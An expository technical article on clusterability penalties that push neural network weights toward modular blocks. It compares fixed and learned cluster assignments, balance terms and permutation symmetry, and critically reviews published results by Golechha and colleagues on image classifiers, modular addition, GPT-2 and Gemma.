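# Fixed and learned cluster assignments in penalties that make neural network weights modular

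## What a clusterability penalty does and where cluster labels enter

A neural network is a chain of layers made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by an adjustable factor called a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a matrix $W$, with one row per neuron in the earlier layer and one column per neuron in the later layer. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from neuron $i$ in the earlier layer to neuron $j$ in the later one. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task.

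A clusterability penalty is a term that researchers add to the training loss. It grows with the amount of weight between different groups of neurons, so training pushes the network toward groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections between them. Researchers want such groups because they could then study one part of a network without following its effects through everything else. They could also switch off or remove a part and expect the rest to keep working.

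Most of these penalties take as input a cluster assignment, which labels each neuron with the cluster it belongs to. Some methods fix the assignment before applying the penalty, others let it change during training, and a few don't use one.

### The weight graph

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) represent a whole network as a weight graph, a set of points with links between some of them. Each neuron is a point, and links join neurons in adjacent layers. A link's strength is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons, so a weight of −3 counts as much as a weight of 3. The graph leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, the points are channels, and a link's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the filter slice that joins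 two channels.

A cluster normally contains some of a weight matrix's input neurons and some of its output neurons, which should connect mainly to each other. A cross-cluster weight joins neurons in two different clusters. If every cross-cluster weight were zero, sorting the neurons by cluster would leave blocks along the diagonal of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. Clusters can also run through several layers, but only if the output neurons of one matrix keep their labels when they serve as the input neurons of the next, as *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) points out.

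### Two measures of separation

Golechha and colleagues measure separation by clusterability, $C$, the share of a matrix's total squared weight that lies inside clusters. Write $r_i$ for the label of input neuron $i$ and $c_j$ for the label of output neuron $j$. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2 \, \mathbb{1}[r_i = c_j]}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[r_i = c_j]$ is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. At $C = 1$ no cross-cluster weight remains. Because of the squaring, a single weight of 4 counts as much as sixteen weights of 1, so a penalty built on $C$ bears hardest on large cross-cluster weights.

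Random weights give a $C$ above zero on average. Suppose $W$ is $n$ by $n$ and there are $k$ clusters, each with $n/k$ input neurons and $n/k$ output neurons. Each cluster's block has $(n/k)^2$ entries, so $n^2/k$ of the $n^2$ entries lie inside clusters. If the weights are drawn at random, independently of the labels, each entry has the same expected share of the squared weight, and the expected $C$ is $1/k$. This chance level is 0.5 for two clusters and 0.25 for four, but it assumes that the clusters are equal in size. If one cluster holds 90% of the neurons on each side and another holds 10%, the expected value is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so a matrix with no structure would look well separated if compared with 0.5.

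The other measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000 for dividing images into regions and which Filan and colleagues applied to the weight graph. The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its links. The volume of a cluster, $\mathrm{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its neurons' degrees, and $\mathrm{cut}(X, \bar X)$ is the total strength of the links that lead from $X$ to neurons outside it. For clusters $X_1, \dots, X_k$,

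$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \frac{\mathrm{cut}(X_l, \bar X_l)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_l)}$$

Each term is the share of one cluster's link weight that leaves it, so lower means cleaner.

Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the probability that a link drawn by the following procedure leaves its cluster, as argued in the appendix of Filan and colleagues' paper. Each link is split in the middle, leaving a stub with the link's full strength on the neuron at each end. One of the $k$ clusters is picked uniformly at random, and then one of its stubs is picked with probability proportional to strength. The stubs in cluster $X_l$ have total strength $\mathrm{vol}(X_l)$, and those whose links lead out of the cluster have total strength $\mathrm{cut}(X_l, \bar X_l)$, so the probability of drawing a link that leaves is $\mathrm{cut}(X_l, \bar X_l)/\mathrm{vol}(X_l)$. Averaging over the $k$ clusters gives n-cut$/k$.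 Because the average is over clusters rather than links, a tiny cluster counts as much as a huge one.

Mathematicians often put the same idea in terms of a random walk that follows links in proportion to their strength. *Kemeny's constant via matrix compression and eigenvalue interlacing* (2026) describes n-cut as the total rate at which such a walk leaves its clusters in one step. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) proves the two-cluster version for graphs that are not bipartite. The weight graph of a plain layered network is bipartite, since links only join odd layers to even ones, but the stub argument still applies to it. von Luxburg also puts a factor of one half in front of the sum, which Filan and colleagues leave out, so n-cut values from different papers are not always on the same scale.

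If links are spread evenly over $k$ equal clusters, a share $(k-1)/k$ of each cluster's link weight goes to other clusters, and n-cut is $k - 1$. Filan and colleagues mostly used $k = 12$, for which this value is 11. Their multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron of the next layer) had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 at the start of training. These are slightly lower than 11, as one would expect when an algorithm searches random weights for the best clusters it can find.

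### The same weights under two sets of labels

Take a layer with four input and four output neurons:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared entries add up to 34. Put neurons 1 and 2 of each side in one cluster and neurons 3 and 4 in the other. The squared weight inside clusters is then 10 in the upper left block and 10 in the lower right, so $C = 20/34 = 0.59$, not far above the chance level of 0.5. Now leave the weights alone and put 1 and 3 together, and 2 and 4 together. The squared weight inside clusters rises to 32 and $C = 32/34 = 0.94$. Writing the rows and columns in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 makes the reason visible:

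$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Only two weights of size 1 now lie outside the blocks.

N-cut also indicates stronger clustering under the labels {1,3} and {2,4}. Under {1,2} and {3,4}, each cluster has volume 16, of which 8 comes from links to the other cluster, so n-cut is exactly 1, the value for evenly spread links. Under {1,3} and {2,4}, n-cut is $2/14 + 2/18 = 0.25$, and the probability of drawing a link that leaves its cluster falls from 0.5 to 0.13. The two measures differ slightly under {1,2} and {3,4}, where $C$ is above chance and n-cut is at its chance value, because $C$ squares the weights and both weights of size 3 happen to fall inside clusters.

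A low $C$ is therefore evidence about the labels as much as about the weights.

### The joint problem and four ways to handle labels

Written out in full, the task is to choose weights and labels together:

$$\min_{W,\,z} \; L_{\text{task}}(W) + \lambda R(W, z)$$

Here $z$ is the whole assignment, $R$ is the penalty (for instance $1 - C$), and $\lambda$ is the penalty strength, which sets how much separation matters relative to task performance. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can change a weight slightly, say from 0.50 to 0.49, but it cannot move a neuron slightly from cluster 2 toward cluster 3, so methods have to treat $z$ differently from $W$.

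The simplest approach is to fix the cluster labels $z$ in advance, so that the penalty $R$ depends only on the weights $W$ and ordinary training can optimize them. Golechha and colleagues do this with equal blocks of consecutive neurons. The best weights for a fixed $z$ can never do better on the combined objective than the best pair of $W$ and $z$. How much worse they do in practice is less clear, because the weights can also adapt to the labels.

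Alternating methods update both the weights and the labels. The weights train for a while under the current labels, then a clustering algorithm or a round of trial swaps produces new labels from the current weights, and the cycle repeats. The labels may never catch up with the weights. *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series* (2025) presents a method that regroups the input variables of a medical prediction model during training. It warns that clusters could fail to form if the weights change much from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. To counter this, the method adds a loss term that tightens clusters and pushes them apart, and uses a moving average to slow the drift of cluster centres.

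A relaxed or soft assignment replaces each label with $k$ probabilities that add up to 1. If input neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $u$ with probability $p_{iu}$ and output neuron $j$ with probability $q_{ju}$, the indicator in the formula for $C$ becomes $\sum_u p_{iu} q_{ju}$, the probability that the two neurons are in the same cluster if their labels are drawn independently. This expression is smooth, so gradient descent can train the memberships along with the weights. Kim, Park and colleagues (2017) learned group memberships jointly with the weights of image classifiers in *SplitNet*.

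The penalty can also leave out $z$. Some quantities that depend only on $W$ are small only if the network can be divided into $k$ weakly linked groups. Filan and colleagues therefore penalised eigenvalues of a matrix built from the weight graph, then ran a clustering algorithm to find the groups.

### Why nobody searches all the labelings

For the 4-by-4 example, a computer could try every list of labels, since eight neurons and two clusters allow only $2^8 = 256$. In general, an $n$-by-$n$ matrix with $k$ clusters allows $k^{2n}$ lists. A 64-by-64 matrix with four clusters, the size of one layer in an image classifier that Golechha and colleagues trained, allows $4^{128}$, about $10^{77}$. They call direct search a "combinatorial explosion" and use a clustering algorithm to measure an ordinary network. The problem is worse during training, because each step changes $W$ and may also change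 the best labels.

As von Luxburg explains, it is fairly easy to find the two-way division of a graph that cuts the least link weight, but the answer often just splits off a single point. Asking for clusters of reasonable size, as n-cut does, makes the problem NP-hard, and so generally regarded as intractable. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It lets labels take any real value, finds the best solution using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, and then rounds the result to whole labels with the k-means algorithm.

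The rounded answer is not guaranteed to be close to the best one. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs with $4m$ points where a balanced division can cut only 2 links, but one version of spectral clustering always cuts $m$. A low $C$ from spectral clustering is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible $C$, and better labels may exist.

### Why learned labels need a balance term

If the labels are free to change, every neuron can end up in the same cluster. No weight then connects different clusters, so $C = 1$, the penalty is zero, and the weights can minimise the task loss as if there were no penalty. No solution of the joint problem as written can do better, but this one doesn't divide the network into modules.

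Less extreme versions are harder to spot. In the 4-by-4 example, output neuron 3 has a single link, of strength 1. Putting it in its own cluster and the other seven neurons in another gives $C = 33/34 = 0.97$, higher than the 0.94 for the sensible labels. N-cut handles this case better because the lone neuron's cluster loses all of its link weight. The total is $1/1 + 1/31 = 1.03$, worse than for either of the earlier labelings. But n-cut can also fail once weights can change. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero from networks trained with a common penalty on squared weights. They traced these to small groups of neurons that had become effectively disconnected from the rest, and retrained those networks.

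The usual remedy is a balance term, an extra penalty on clusters of unequal size. Soft assignments complicate this remedy because they can fail in two ways. *Simplifying Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (Bianchi, 2022) describes both: all neurons can end up in one cluster, or every neuron can spread its membership evenly over all $k$. With even spreading, $\sum_u p_{iu} q_{ju}$ equals $1/k$ for every pair of neurons, so $C$ stays at $1/k$ whatever the weights are, and the penalty no longer affects them. The memberships get no gradient either, since all clusters are alike. This is presumably why the membership variables start at non-uniform values in the patent application for SplitNet, *Electronic Apparatus and Method for Optimizing Trained Model* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2018).

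A term that looks only at cluster sizes misses the evenly spread case. Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, add up the membership probabilities in each cluster to get sizes $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for $n$ points and penalise

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{n}\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_u s_u^2} - 1$$

This term is 0 when clusters are equal in size and $\sqrt{k} - 1$ when one cluster has everything. (The paper gives the upper end as 1, which the formula yields only for $k = 4$.) Memberships spread evenly across clusters also produce equal sizes, so they also score 0. Bianchi's term discourages both evenly spread memberships and putting everything in one cluster by rewarding a high value of $\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{S^\top S}$, where $S$ is the table of membership probabilities. For 64 neurons and four clusters, this value is 4 if memberships are evenly spread, 8 if everything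 is in one cluster, and 16 if there are four equal clusters with definite members. Hwang and colleagues use one term to keep the groups from overlapping and another to stop any group from growing too large.

A balance term can also be too strong. Tsitsulin and colleagues found that the balance term in an earlier method, MinCutPool, dominated training on a citation network until the cut was worse than random. By contrast, in Bianchi's later tests MinCutPool recovered papers' known topics better than Tsitsulin and colleagues' own method on two of four citation networks, and worse on one of the others. *Deep Modularity Networks with Diversity-Preserving Regularization* (2025) tries several new terms that spread points across clusters but still relies on Tsitsulin and colleagues' term as the main safeguard on cluster size. All of this work clusters graphs with fixed links. Under a clusterability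 penalty the links also change during training, so this evidence is only a rough guide to how strong the balance term should be. The question doesn't arise with fixed labels of equal size, because training can't change the cluster sizes.

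## Fixed equal blocks: the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues

Golechha and colleagues took the simplest approach to labels, fixing them in advance. They published several versions of the method, and the differences matter for the results. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) took the labels from a clustering algorithm run on a partly trained network. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, published in February 2025, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used arbitrary blocks instead. They revised that paper in July 2025, renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* and dropped one of its main claims.

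### The loss

In the July 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues split the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into $k = 4$ blocks of equal size, following the order in which the neurons happen to be stored. In a 64-by-64 layer, neurons 1 to 16 on each side form cluster 1, neurons 17 to 32 form cluster 2, and so on. The blocks are consecutive only because that makes the matrix easier to look at. The loss is

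$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda C$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. If several matrices are penalised, $\lambda$ multiplies the sum of their $C$ values. (In the list of training steps the penalty has a plus sign, which is right only if the term there stands for $-C$ or $1 - C$.)

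$C$ is based on Newman's modularity, a standard score for groups in networks whose links are either present or absent. Newman's score subtracts the links expected by chance, so putting every point in one cluster scores zero. Golechha and colleagues drop the subtraction. Fixed equal blocks already rule out a single all-inclusive cluster, so the loss doesn't need that safeguard. They also square the weights so that positive and negative weights don't cancel. The 2024 formula had no squares, and as printed it can exceed its intended maximum of 1. For example, a layer with one within-cluster weight of 3 and one cross-cluster weight of −1 scores $3/(3-1) = 1.5$.

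### What the gradient does to each weight

Write $I$ for the squared weight inside clusters and $S$ for the total squared weight, so $C = I/S$. A small change in $W_{ij}$ changes $S$ at the rate $2W_{ij}$. It changes $I$ at the same rate if the weight lies inside a cluster and leaves $I$ alone otherwise. Let "inside" be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{2W_{ij}\cdot\text{inside}\cdot S - 2W_{ij}\, I}{S^2} = \frac{2W_{ij}\,(\text{inside} - C)}{S}$$

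The loss contains $-\lambda C$, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $2\eta\lambda W_{ij}(\text{inside} - C)/S$ to the weight. For an inside weight, the factor in parentheses is $1 - C$, which is positive, so the weight moves away from zero. For a cross-cluster weight, the factor is $-C$, so the weight moves toward zero.

In the 4-by-4 matrix from the previous section, with neurons 1 and 2 in one cluster and 3 and 4 in the other, $S = 34$ and $C = 20/34$. The gradient of $C$ with respect to the within-cluster weight of 3 in the top left corner is $2 \cdot 3 \cdot (1 - 20/34)/34 = 0.073$, so the penalty makes that weight grow. For the cross-cluster weight of 2 in row 3, column 1, the gradient is $2 \cdot 2 \cdot (0 - 20/34)/34 = -0.069$, so the weight shrinks. Weights of zero have zero gradient, so the penalty doesn't change them.

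The balance between the two effects changes during training. With four clusters and random weights, $C$ starts near 0.25. The penalty then pushes inside weights away from zero with a relative strength of 0.75 and pulls cross-cluster weights of the same size toward zero with a relative strength of 0.25, so it mostly increases the weights inside the blocks. As $C$ approaches 1, the push on inside weights nearly disappears and the pull on cross-cluster weights reaches almost full strength.

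Shrinking all the weights doesn't lower the penalty. Halving every weight cuts both $I$ and $S$ to a quarter and leaves $C$ the same. With a simpler penalty, such as the sum of squared cross-cluster weights, the network could easily lower the penalty without separating the clusters. The networks that Golechha and colleagues trained on images use the ReLU function, which passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next leaves the output of such a network unchanged, but it would cut the simpler penalty on the first layer to a quarter.

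A subtler kind of rescaling can still raise $C$. In a ReLU network without biases, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, or do the reverse, without changing the output. If one uses this to scale up by 10 both the outgoing weights of the neuron at the start of an inside weight and the incoming weights of the neuron at its end, that weight grows by a factor of 100 while the rest of its row and column grow by 10. Larger factors bring $C$ as close to 1 as one likes, still without changing the output. It's unclear how much this happens in training, but a high $C$ alone doesn't prove that little information crosses between clusters. Experiments that switch clusters off are better evidence, since rescaling can't change their outcome.

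The penalty's pull on a cross-cluster weight is proportional to the weight, so it fades as the weight shrinks and rarely produces an exact zero. Because $C$ is computed from squared weights, a value of 0.99 leaves more connection between the clusters than one might expect. In a 64-by-64 layer with four blocks and $C = 0.99$, the 1,024 inside weights hold 99% of the total squared weight and the 3,072 cross-cluster weights hold 1%. A typical cross-cluster weight is then about 6% as large as a typical inside weight. If all the weights in each group were equal in size, the cross-cluster weights would hold about 15% of the total absolute weight, and n-cut would be about 0.6, compared with 3 if the weight were spread evenly across the layer.

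### How strong the penalty is

Golechha and colleagues give $\lambda = 40$ in the text of the 2025 paper but 20 in its table of settings. The 2024 paper's table also lists 20, so that value may be a leftover. They found that results were stable across values of $\lambda$, so the discrepancy matters little for the conclusions, though someone reproducing a particular run would need to know about it.

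Both values of $\lambda$ are large. Raising $C$ from 0.25 to 1 lowers the loss by 15 at $\lambda = 20$ and by 30 at $\lambda = 40$, whereas a classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. A final $C$ close to 1 is therefore expected, and it is more informative to measure how much task performance falls as a result.

The optimiser probably also contributes to the stability. The image classifiers were trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Where the penalty dominates a weight's gradient, doubling $\lambda$ doubles both the gradient and the number that Adam divides by, so the step hardly changes.

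### Spectral labels against arbitrary blocks

Before using arbitrary blocks, Golechha and colleagues tried to find good labels with an algorithm adapted from Filan and colleagues' spectral clustering. It takes a table of similarities between input and output neurons and divides each entry by the square roots of its row and column totals, so that neurons with strong links everywhere don't dominate. It then computes the $k$ leading singular vectors of the result, which replace the eigenvectors of ordinary spectral clustering, and groups the neurons with k-means.

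They tried two similarity tables. One was the weight matrix itself, and the other was computed from gradients, reasoning that weights which change together during training probably belong to the same part of the computation. They found little structure with either table in a network trained without the penalty on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Even with two clusters, $C$ reached only about 0.6, against a chance level of 0.5.

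Golechha and colleagues' training runs with the penalty are the closest this work comes to a direct comparison of label sources. Gradient-based labels gave slightly better starting points, but the gains did not last through training, so they switched to arbitrary blocks. They also varied how long the network trained on the task alone before they added the penalty. In the 2024 paper they used one epoch, to let important connections form first. In the 2025 paper they found that their results did not vary with the length of this phase, and they left it out for most results.

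Both findings are remarks in the method section. The paper doesn't tabulate the final $C$ and accuracy for each source of labels, or give the number of repeated runs. If gradient-based labels had ended at 0.98 and arbitrary blocks at 0.97, it would still be fair to write that the gain did not last. The paper also doesn't make clear how long the networks had trained when the labels were compared. This matters a lot because without a warm-up phase the weights are random and the neurons of a layer are interchangeable, so a clustering algorithm has nothing to find. A fairer test would give spectral labels and arbitrary blocks the same long warm-up.

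The algorithm as printed also runs k-means separately on input neurons and output neurons, with no step for matching the two sets of clusters. Four clusters allow 24 pairings, and $C$ can be high under one and low under another. If the code picked a pairing arbitrarily, the spectral labels would look worse at the start of training than they were. This would affect the final $C$ less, because the penalty strengthens links within whatever pairs it is given.

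The interchangeability argument doesn't hold for the language models, which Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned from existing weights. Those weights already have structure, and blocks drawn in storage order may cut across it. It is unclear from the remark about spectral labels whether anyone made the comparison on these models.

### Image classifiers and the size of their circuits

Golechha and colleagues trained two small image classifiers. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For CIFAR-10, they used a network with one convolutional layer of 16 channels, followed by fully connected layers of 64 neurons. In the 2024 paper, they trained the networks for one ordinary epoch and ten with the penalty. Clusterability rose to 0.99, and the networks performed about as well as the originals.

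Golechha and colleagues report that the clustered CIFAR-10 model is more than 95% accurate on every class. A network with a single small convolutional layer normally scores far lower on images it hasn't seen, so this is presumably training accuracy. If so, the network could still fit its training data with the penalty on, but the figure doesn't show whether separating the clusters made it less accurate on new images.

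The main benefit they measured was smaller circuits, the parts of a network needed for a particular task. For each class they removed connections one at a time, kept a removal if performance on that class held up, and counted what remained as a share of the whole network. On CIFAR-10 the unclustered model's circuits had on average 61.25% more parameters than the clustered model's, with individual classes ranging from 33% to 90%. On MNIST the ten classes ranged from 8% to 68% and averaged about 38%.

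These numbers probably did not come from arbitrary blocks. The ten CIFAR-10 figures, the ten MNIST figures and the 61.25% average all appear unchanged in the 2024 paper, which took its labels from spectral clustering on the weights after one epoch. Two different sets of labels are very unlikely to give identical results for all twenty classes, so the later versions most likely reprinted the earlier results. If so, the reduction in circuit size is evidence for the penalty with spectral labels, and only indirectly for fixed blocks.

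Golechha and colleagues also miscount connections in the 2025 paper. They report 1,024 cross-cluster weights, but that is the number inside clusters. A 64-by-64 layer has 4,096 weights, of which the four 16-by-16 blocks hold $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$, leaving 3,072 between clusters. They also give the network 271,424 parameters, but the layer sizes in their table of settings add up to 267,312. One more 64-by-64 layer and 16 biases would make up the difference exactly.

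The correction matters because the circuits are so small. The 3,072 cross-cluster weights in one layer are only about 1.1% of the network, but they outnumber the weights in an entire circuit, which has at most about 2,700 parameters, or roughly 1% of the network. Circuits could therefore shrink simply because the penalty has already removed most of the connections they would otherwise use in that layer. A control would settle this by measuring the circuits of a network trained with a penalty that thins out the same layer just as much without forming blocks. Neither the 2024 paper nor the February 2025 version includes one.

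### The theoretical argument for simpler networks

In the February 2025 version, Golechha and colleagues also argue theoretically that separation simplifies what a network can compute. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and is linear within each. The number of regions depends on how many patterns of active and inactive neurons are possible, which is at most $2^n$ for a layer of $n$ neurons. They claim that splitting a layer into clusters replaces this bound with a much smaller sum, with one term per cluster.

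That step looks wrong. The clusters all run at the same time, so any pattern in one can occur with any pattern in another, and the numbers of patterns multiply. Three neurons in three separate clusters, each reading its own input, have $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ patterns, while adding would give 6. A layer split into clusters can compute fewer functions because most of its weights are zero, but the number of patterns isn't evidence for this.

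Their other argument concerns how many nearly perpendicular directions a layer can hold, since networks seem to store features along such directions. They use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which $n$ dimensions can hold about $e^{\epsilon^2 n/8}$ of them within an error $\epsilon$. Ignoring the constants, they get $e^{n}$ for a whole layer and a sum of much smaller exponentials for a layer split into clusters. With the constants included, the two values are nearly equal at the layer sizes they trained. For 64 neurons and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the formula gives about 7.4 directions for the whole layer and 6.6 for four clusters of 16. Both are below the 64 exactly perpendicular directions in any 64-dimensional space. The lemma also gives only a lower bound, so a smaller value for the clustered layer doesn't prove that it can hold fewer features.

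### Modular addition

The clearest success is on a small mathematical task, in which the network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder of their sum after division by 113. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a width of 128 and penalised all its components. The network solved the task completely, and $C$ rose to nearly 1 in every component.

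So full separation causes no measurable loss of performance on at least one task. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that an ordinary network of this type does the addition by representing numbers as waves of a few frequencies and combining them with trigonometric identities. The modular network's input representations have a similar set of frequencies, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that it learned the same algorithm. The similarity is suggestive, but a network could encode its inputs this way and still combine them by another method. Modular addition is also unusually easy to cluster, because a network can process different frequencies largely independently and so put them in different clusters without losing much.

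### GPT-2 and Gemma

For language models, Golechha and colleagues added the penalty while fine-tuning existing networks. They mainly used GPT-2 small and Wikipedia text. They also fine-tuned Pythia-70m, another small model, mostly to vary the number of clusters. Each layer of GPT-2 contains a multilayer perceptron with an input matrix, which reads the numbers passed between layers, and an output matrix, which writes back to them.

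Golechha and colleagues measured how far each of these matrices could be separated on its own. They trained with the penalty until $C$ stopped rising or performance began to drop, and called the value at that point the matrix's maximum clusterability. Input matrices reached higher maxima than output matrices in every layer except the first. They give no threshold for a drop in performance, and the maxima come from separate experiments. A model with every matrix at its maximum could perform much worse than any of those runs, since small drops in performance can add up.

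In a further experiment they penalised the input matrices of all layers together and stopped training after one epoch to avoid overfitting. The penalty doesn't cover the output matrices or the attention components, which move information between words, so these can still connect any cluster with any other. High clusterability in the input matrices therefore doesn't divide GPT-2 into four separate networks.

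The July 2025 version adds a test on a model from Google's Gemma family, trained on chemistry questions about topics such as naming organic compounds, oxidation states and reaction rates. The modular model performed worse than the non-modular one. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper the same month, explaining that further experiments had shown the techniques did not scale well. On the published evidence, separation barely reduces performance in small networks and on one mathematical task, but does reduce it in at least one larger model. How the drop in performance grows with model size is unknown, because no one has reported results for a series of models that differ only in size.

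### Whether the clusters specialise

A researcher who wants to study one cluster on its own needs the clusters to be weakly linked and to do different things. Golechha and colleagues tested the second condition with two interventions. They set the activations of all clusters but one to zero to see whether that cluster is sufficient for a prediction, and they set only one cluster's activations to zero to see whether it is necessary. In the February 2025 version, they found clusters on CIFAR-10 that were both sufficient and necessary for a certain class, such as one for deer and another for trucks, and concluded that clusters specialise. They withdrew that conclusion in the July 2025 version, reporting that the clustered models were no more specialised than ordinary ones, although their circuits were smaller.

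The GPT-2 results already suggested this. In about 30% of the examples, the non-modular model failed whichever single cluster it had to rely on, compared with only about 1% for the modular model. According to the paper's appendix, three of the four clusters in the modular model could typically each give the right answer alone, so these clusters were redundant rather than specialised in different subjects. The rest of the network also keeps running in these tests, and it may need little help from the penalised layers to predict many words.

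Nothing in the loss rewards specialisation. $C$ depends only on the sizes and positions of the weights, so four clusters that each learn the same thing score as well as four that divide the work. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes the clusterability penalty as concentrating weights in predefined groups, and proposes that modules compete for inputs instead, so that training decides which module handles what. Modules trained this way sorted images by class while the network kept its accuracy. The paper concludes that the choice of module carries information about the class, but that this isn't enough to claim that the whole network computes in modules.

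## When it matters which neurons go into which cluster

For a network trained from scratch, the arbitrary blocks that Golechha and colleagues used are no worse than any other assignment of hidden neurons to clusters of the same sizes that is chosen in advance, because of a symmetry between hidden neurons. This claim has several exceptions, one of which covers the experiments on language models.

### Why hidden neurons are interchangeable

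Two neurons in the same hidden layer can trade places without changing the function the network computes, as long as each takes over the other's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. The next layer receives the same numbers in a different order and multiplies each by the same weight as before. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes such a swap as a move to a different point in the space of possible weights.

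Initialization normally draws all the weights between two layers independently from one distribution, so starting weights $w$ are as likely as $Pw$, the same weights after the reshuffling $P$.

Training preserves this symmetry. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a loss $f$ that doesn't depend on the neurons' names, so that $f(Pw) = f(w)$. The chain rule then gives $\nabla f(Pw) = P\,\nabla f(w)$, so renaming the neurons renames the gradient in the same way. One step from the renamed weights therefore gives the same result as taking the step from the original weights and then renaming, and by induction this holds for the whole run. The same is true of Adam if its running averages start at zero, all interchangeable weights share the same settings, and the stopping rule doesn't depend on the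 names.

A clusterability penalty with fixed labels needs one more step, because it does depend on names. Swapping neurons 2 and 3 changes $C$ if they belong to different clusters. Piven and colleagues point out a similar problem with a fixed dropout mask, a list of neurons that stay switched off throughout training: only renamings that leave the mask unchanged are still symmetries. For cluster labels, the solution is to rename the labels along with the neurons. Let $z$ be the original labeling and $\pi z$ the labeling in which each label has moved with its neuron. The penalty has the same value for $(Pw, \pi z)$ as for $(w, z)$, so the previous argument goes through. If $T_z(w)$ is the network that training produces from start $w$ under labels $z$, then

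$$T_{\pi z}(Pw) = P\,T_z(w)$$

Since $Pw$ and $w$ are equally likely as initial weights, networks trained under $\pi z$ have the same distribution as networks trained under $z$, apart from the neurons' names. Accuracy, $C$, n-cut and circuit size don't depend on names, so their distributions are also the same. If two labelings agree on the size of every cluster in every hidden layer, renaming neurons turns one into the other, so only those sizes and $k$ can affect these distributions.

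The result is about distributions, not single runs. Two labelings applied to the same starting weights will usually give different networks, just as two random seeds do. Someone who tries ten labelings with one run each and keeps the best has probably found a lucky run rather than a good labeling.

It also covers only labels chosen without looking at the weights. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues note in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that the random initial weights of a symmetric layer determine which neuron takes on which feature. Any useful information about how to group the neurons therefore has to come from the weights of that run.

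### How much the starting weights can help

Before training, the weights contain a little structure by accident. Take one neuron with $n$ random incoming weights and divide its inputs into $k$ equal clusters. Each cluster holds on average a share $1/k$ of the neuron's squared incoming weight. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of that share is about

$$\frac{1}{k}\sqrt{\frac{2(k-1)}{n}}$$

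For $k = 4$ and $n = 64$, the standard deviation of a cluster's share of an output neuron's squared weight is 0.077. The largest of the four shares is on average about 1.19 standard deviations above the mean, so the best cluster holds about 0.34 of the squared weight, compared with 0.25 for a cluster chosen at random. Giving each output neuron the label of its best input cluster would start the layer at roughly $C = 0.34$, or slightly less if the output clusters must be equal in size.

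The 2 in the formula comes from the normal distribution. The library PyTorch draws weights from a uniform distribution by default, which has no extreme values, and the 2 becomes 0.8. The head start is then smaller:

| Incoming weights $n$ | Best of four clusters, normal weights | Best of four clusters, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 256 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

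An algorithm that chose input and output labels together could find up to roughly twice the gain over chance, but that gain also shrinks with the square root of the width. The penalty raises $C$ from 0.25 to about 0.99 in a small classifier. Starting at 0.34 covers little of that distance, which fits the remark by Golechha and colleagues that the gains from better starting labels did not last. Better starting labels might matter more with a weak penalty or a very short run.

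After some ordinary training, the weights contain structure learned from the task, so neither the symmetry argument nor this calculation limits how much labels computed at that point can help.

### Inputs, outputs and clusters that must line up

Input and output neurons have fixed meanings, so Piven and colleagues leave them out of the renaming. An MNIST image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so splitting its pixels into four consecutive blocks gives each cluster seven rows. A first-layer neuron in cluster 1 would then get most of its input from the top quarter of the image. Assigning pixels to clusters at random would instead give each cluster a coarse version of the whole digit, and the network would probably classify better. A similar choice arises for output classes, such as whether cats and dogs should share a cluster.

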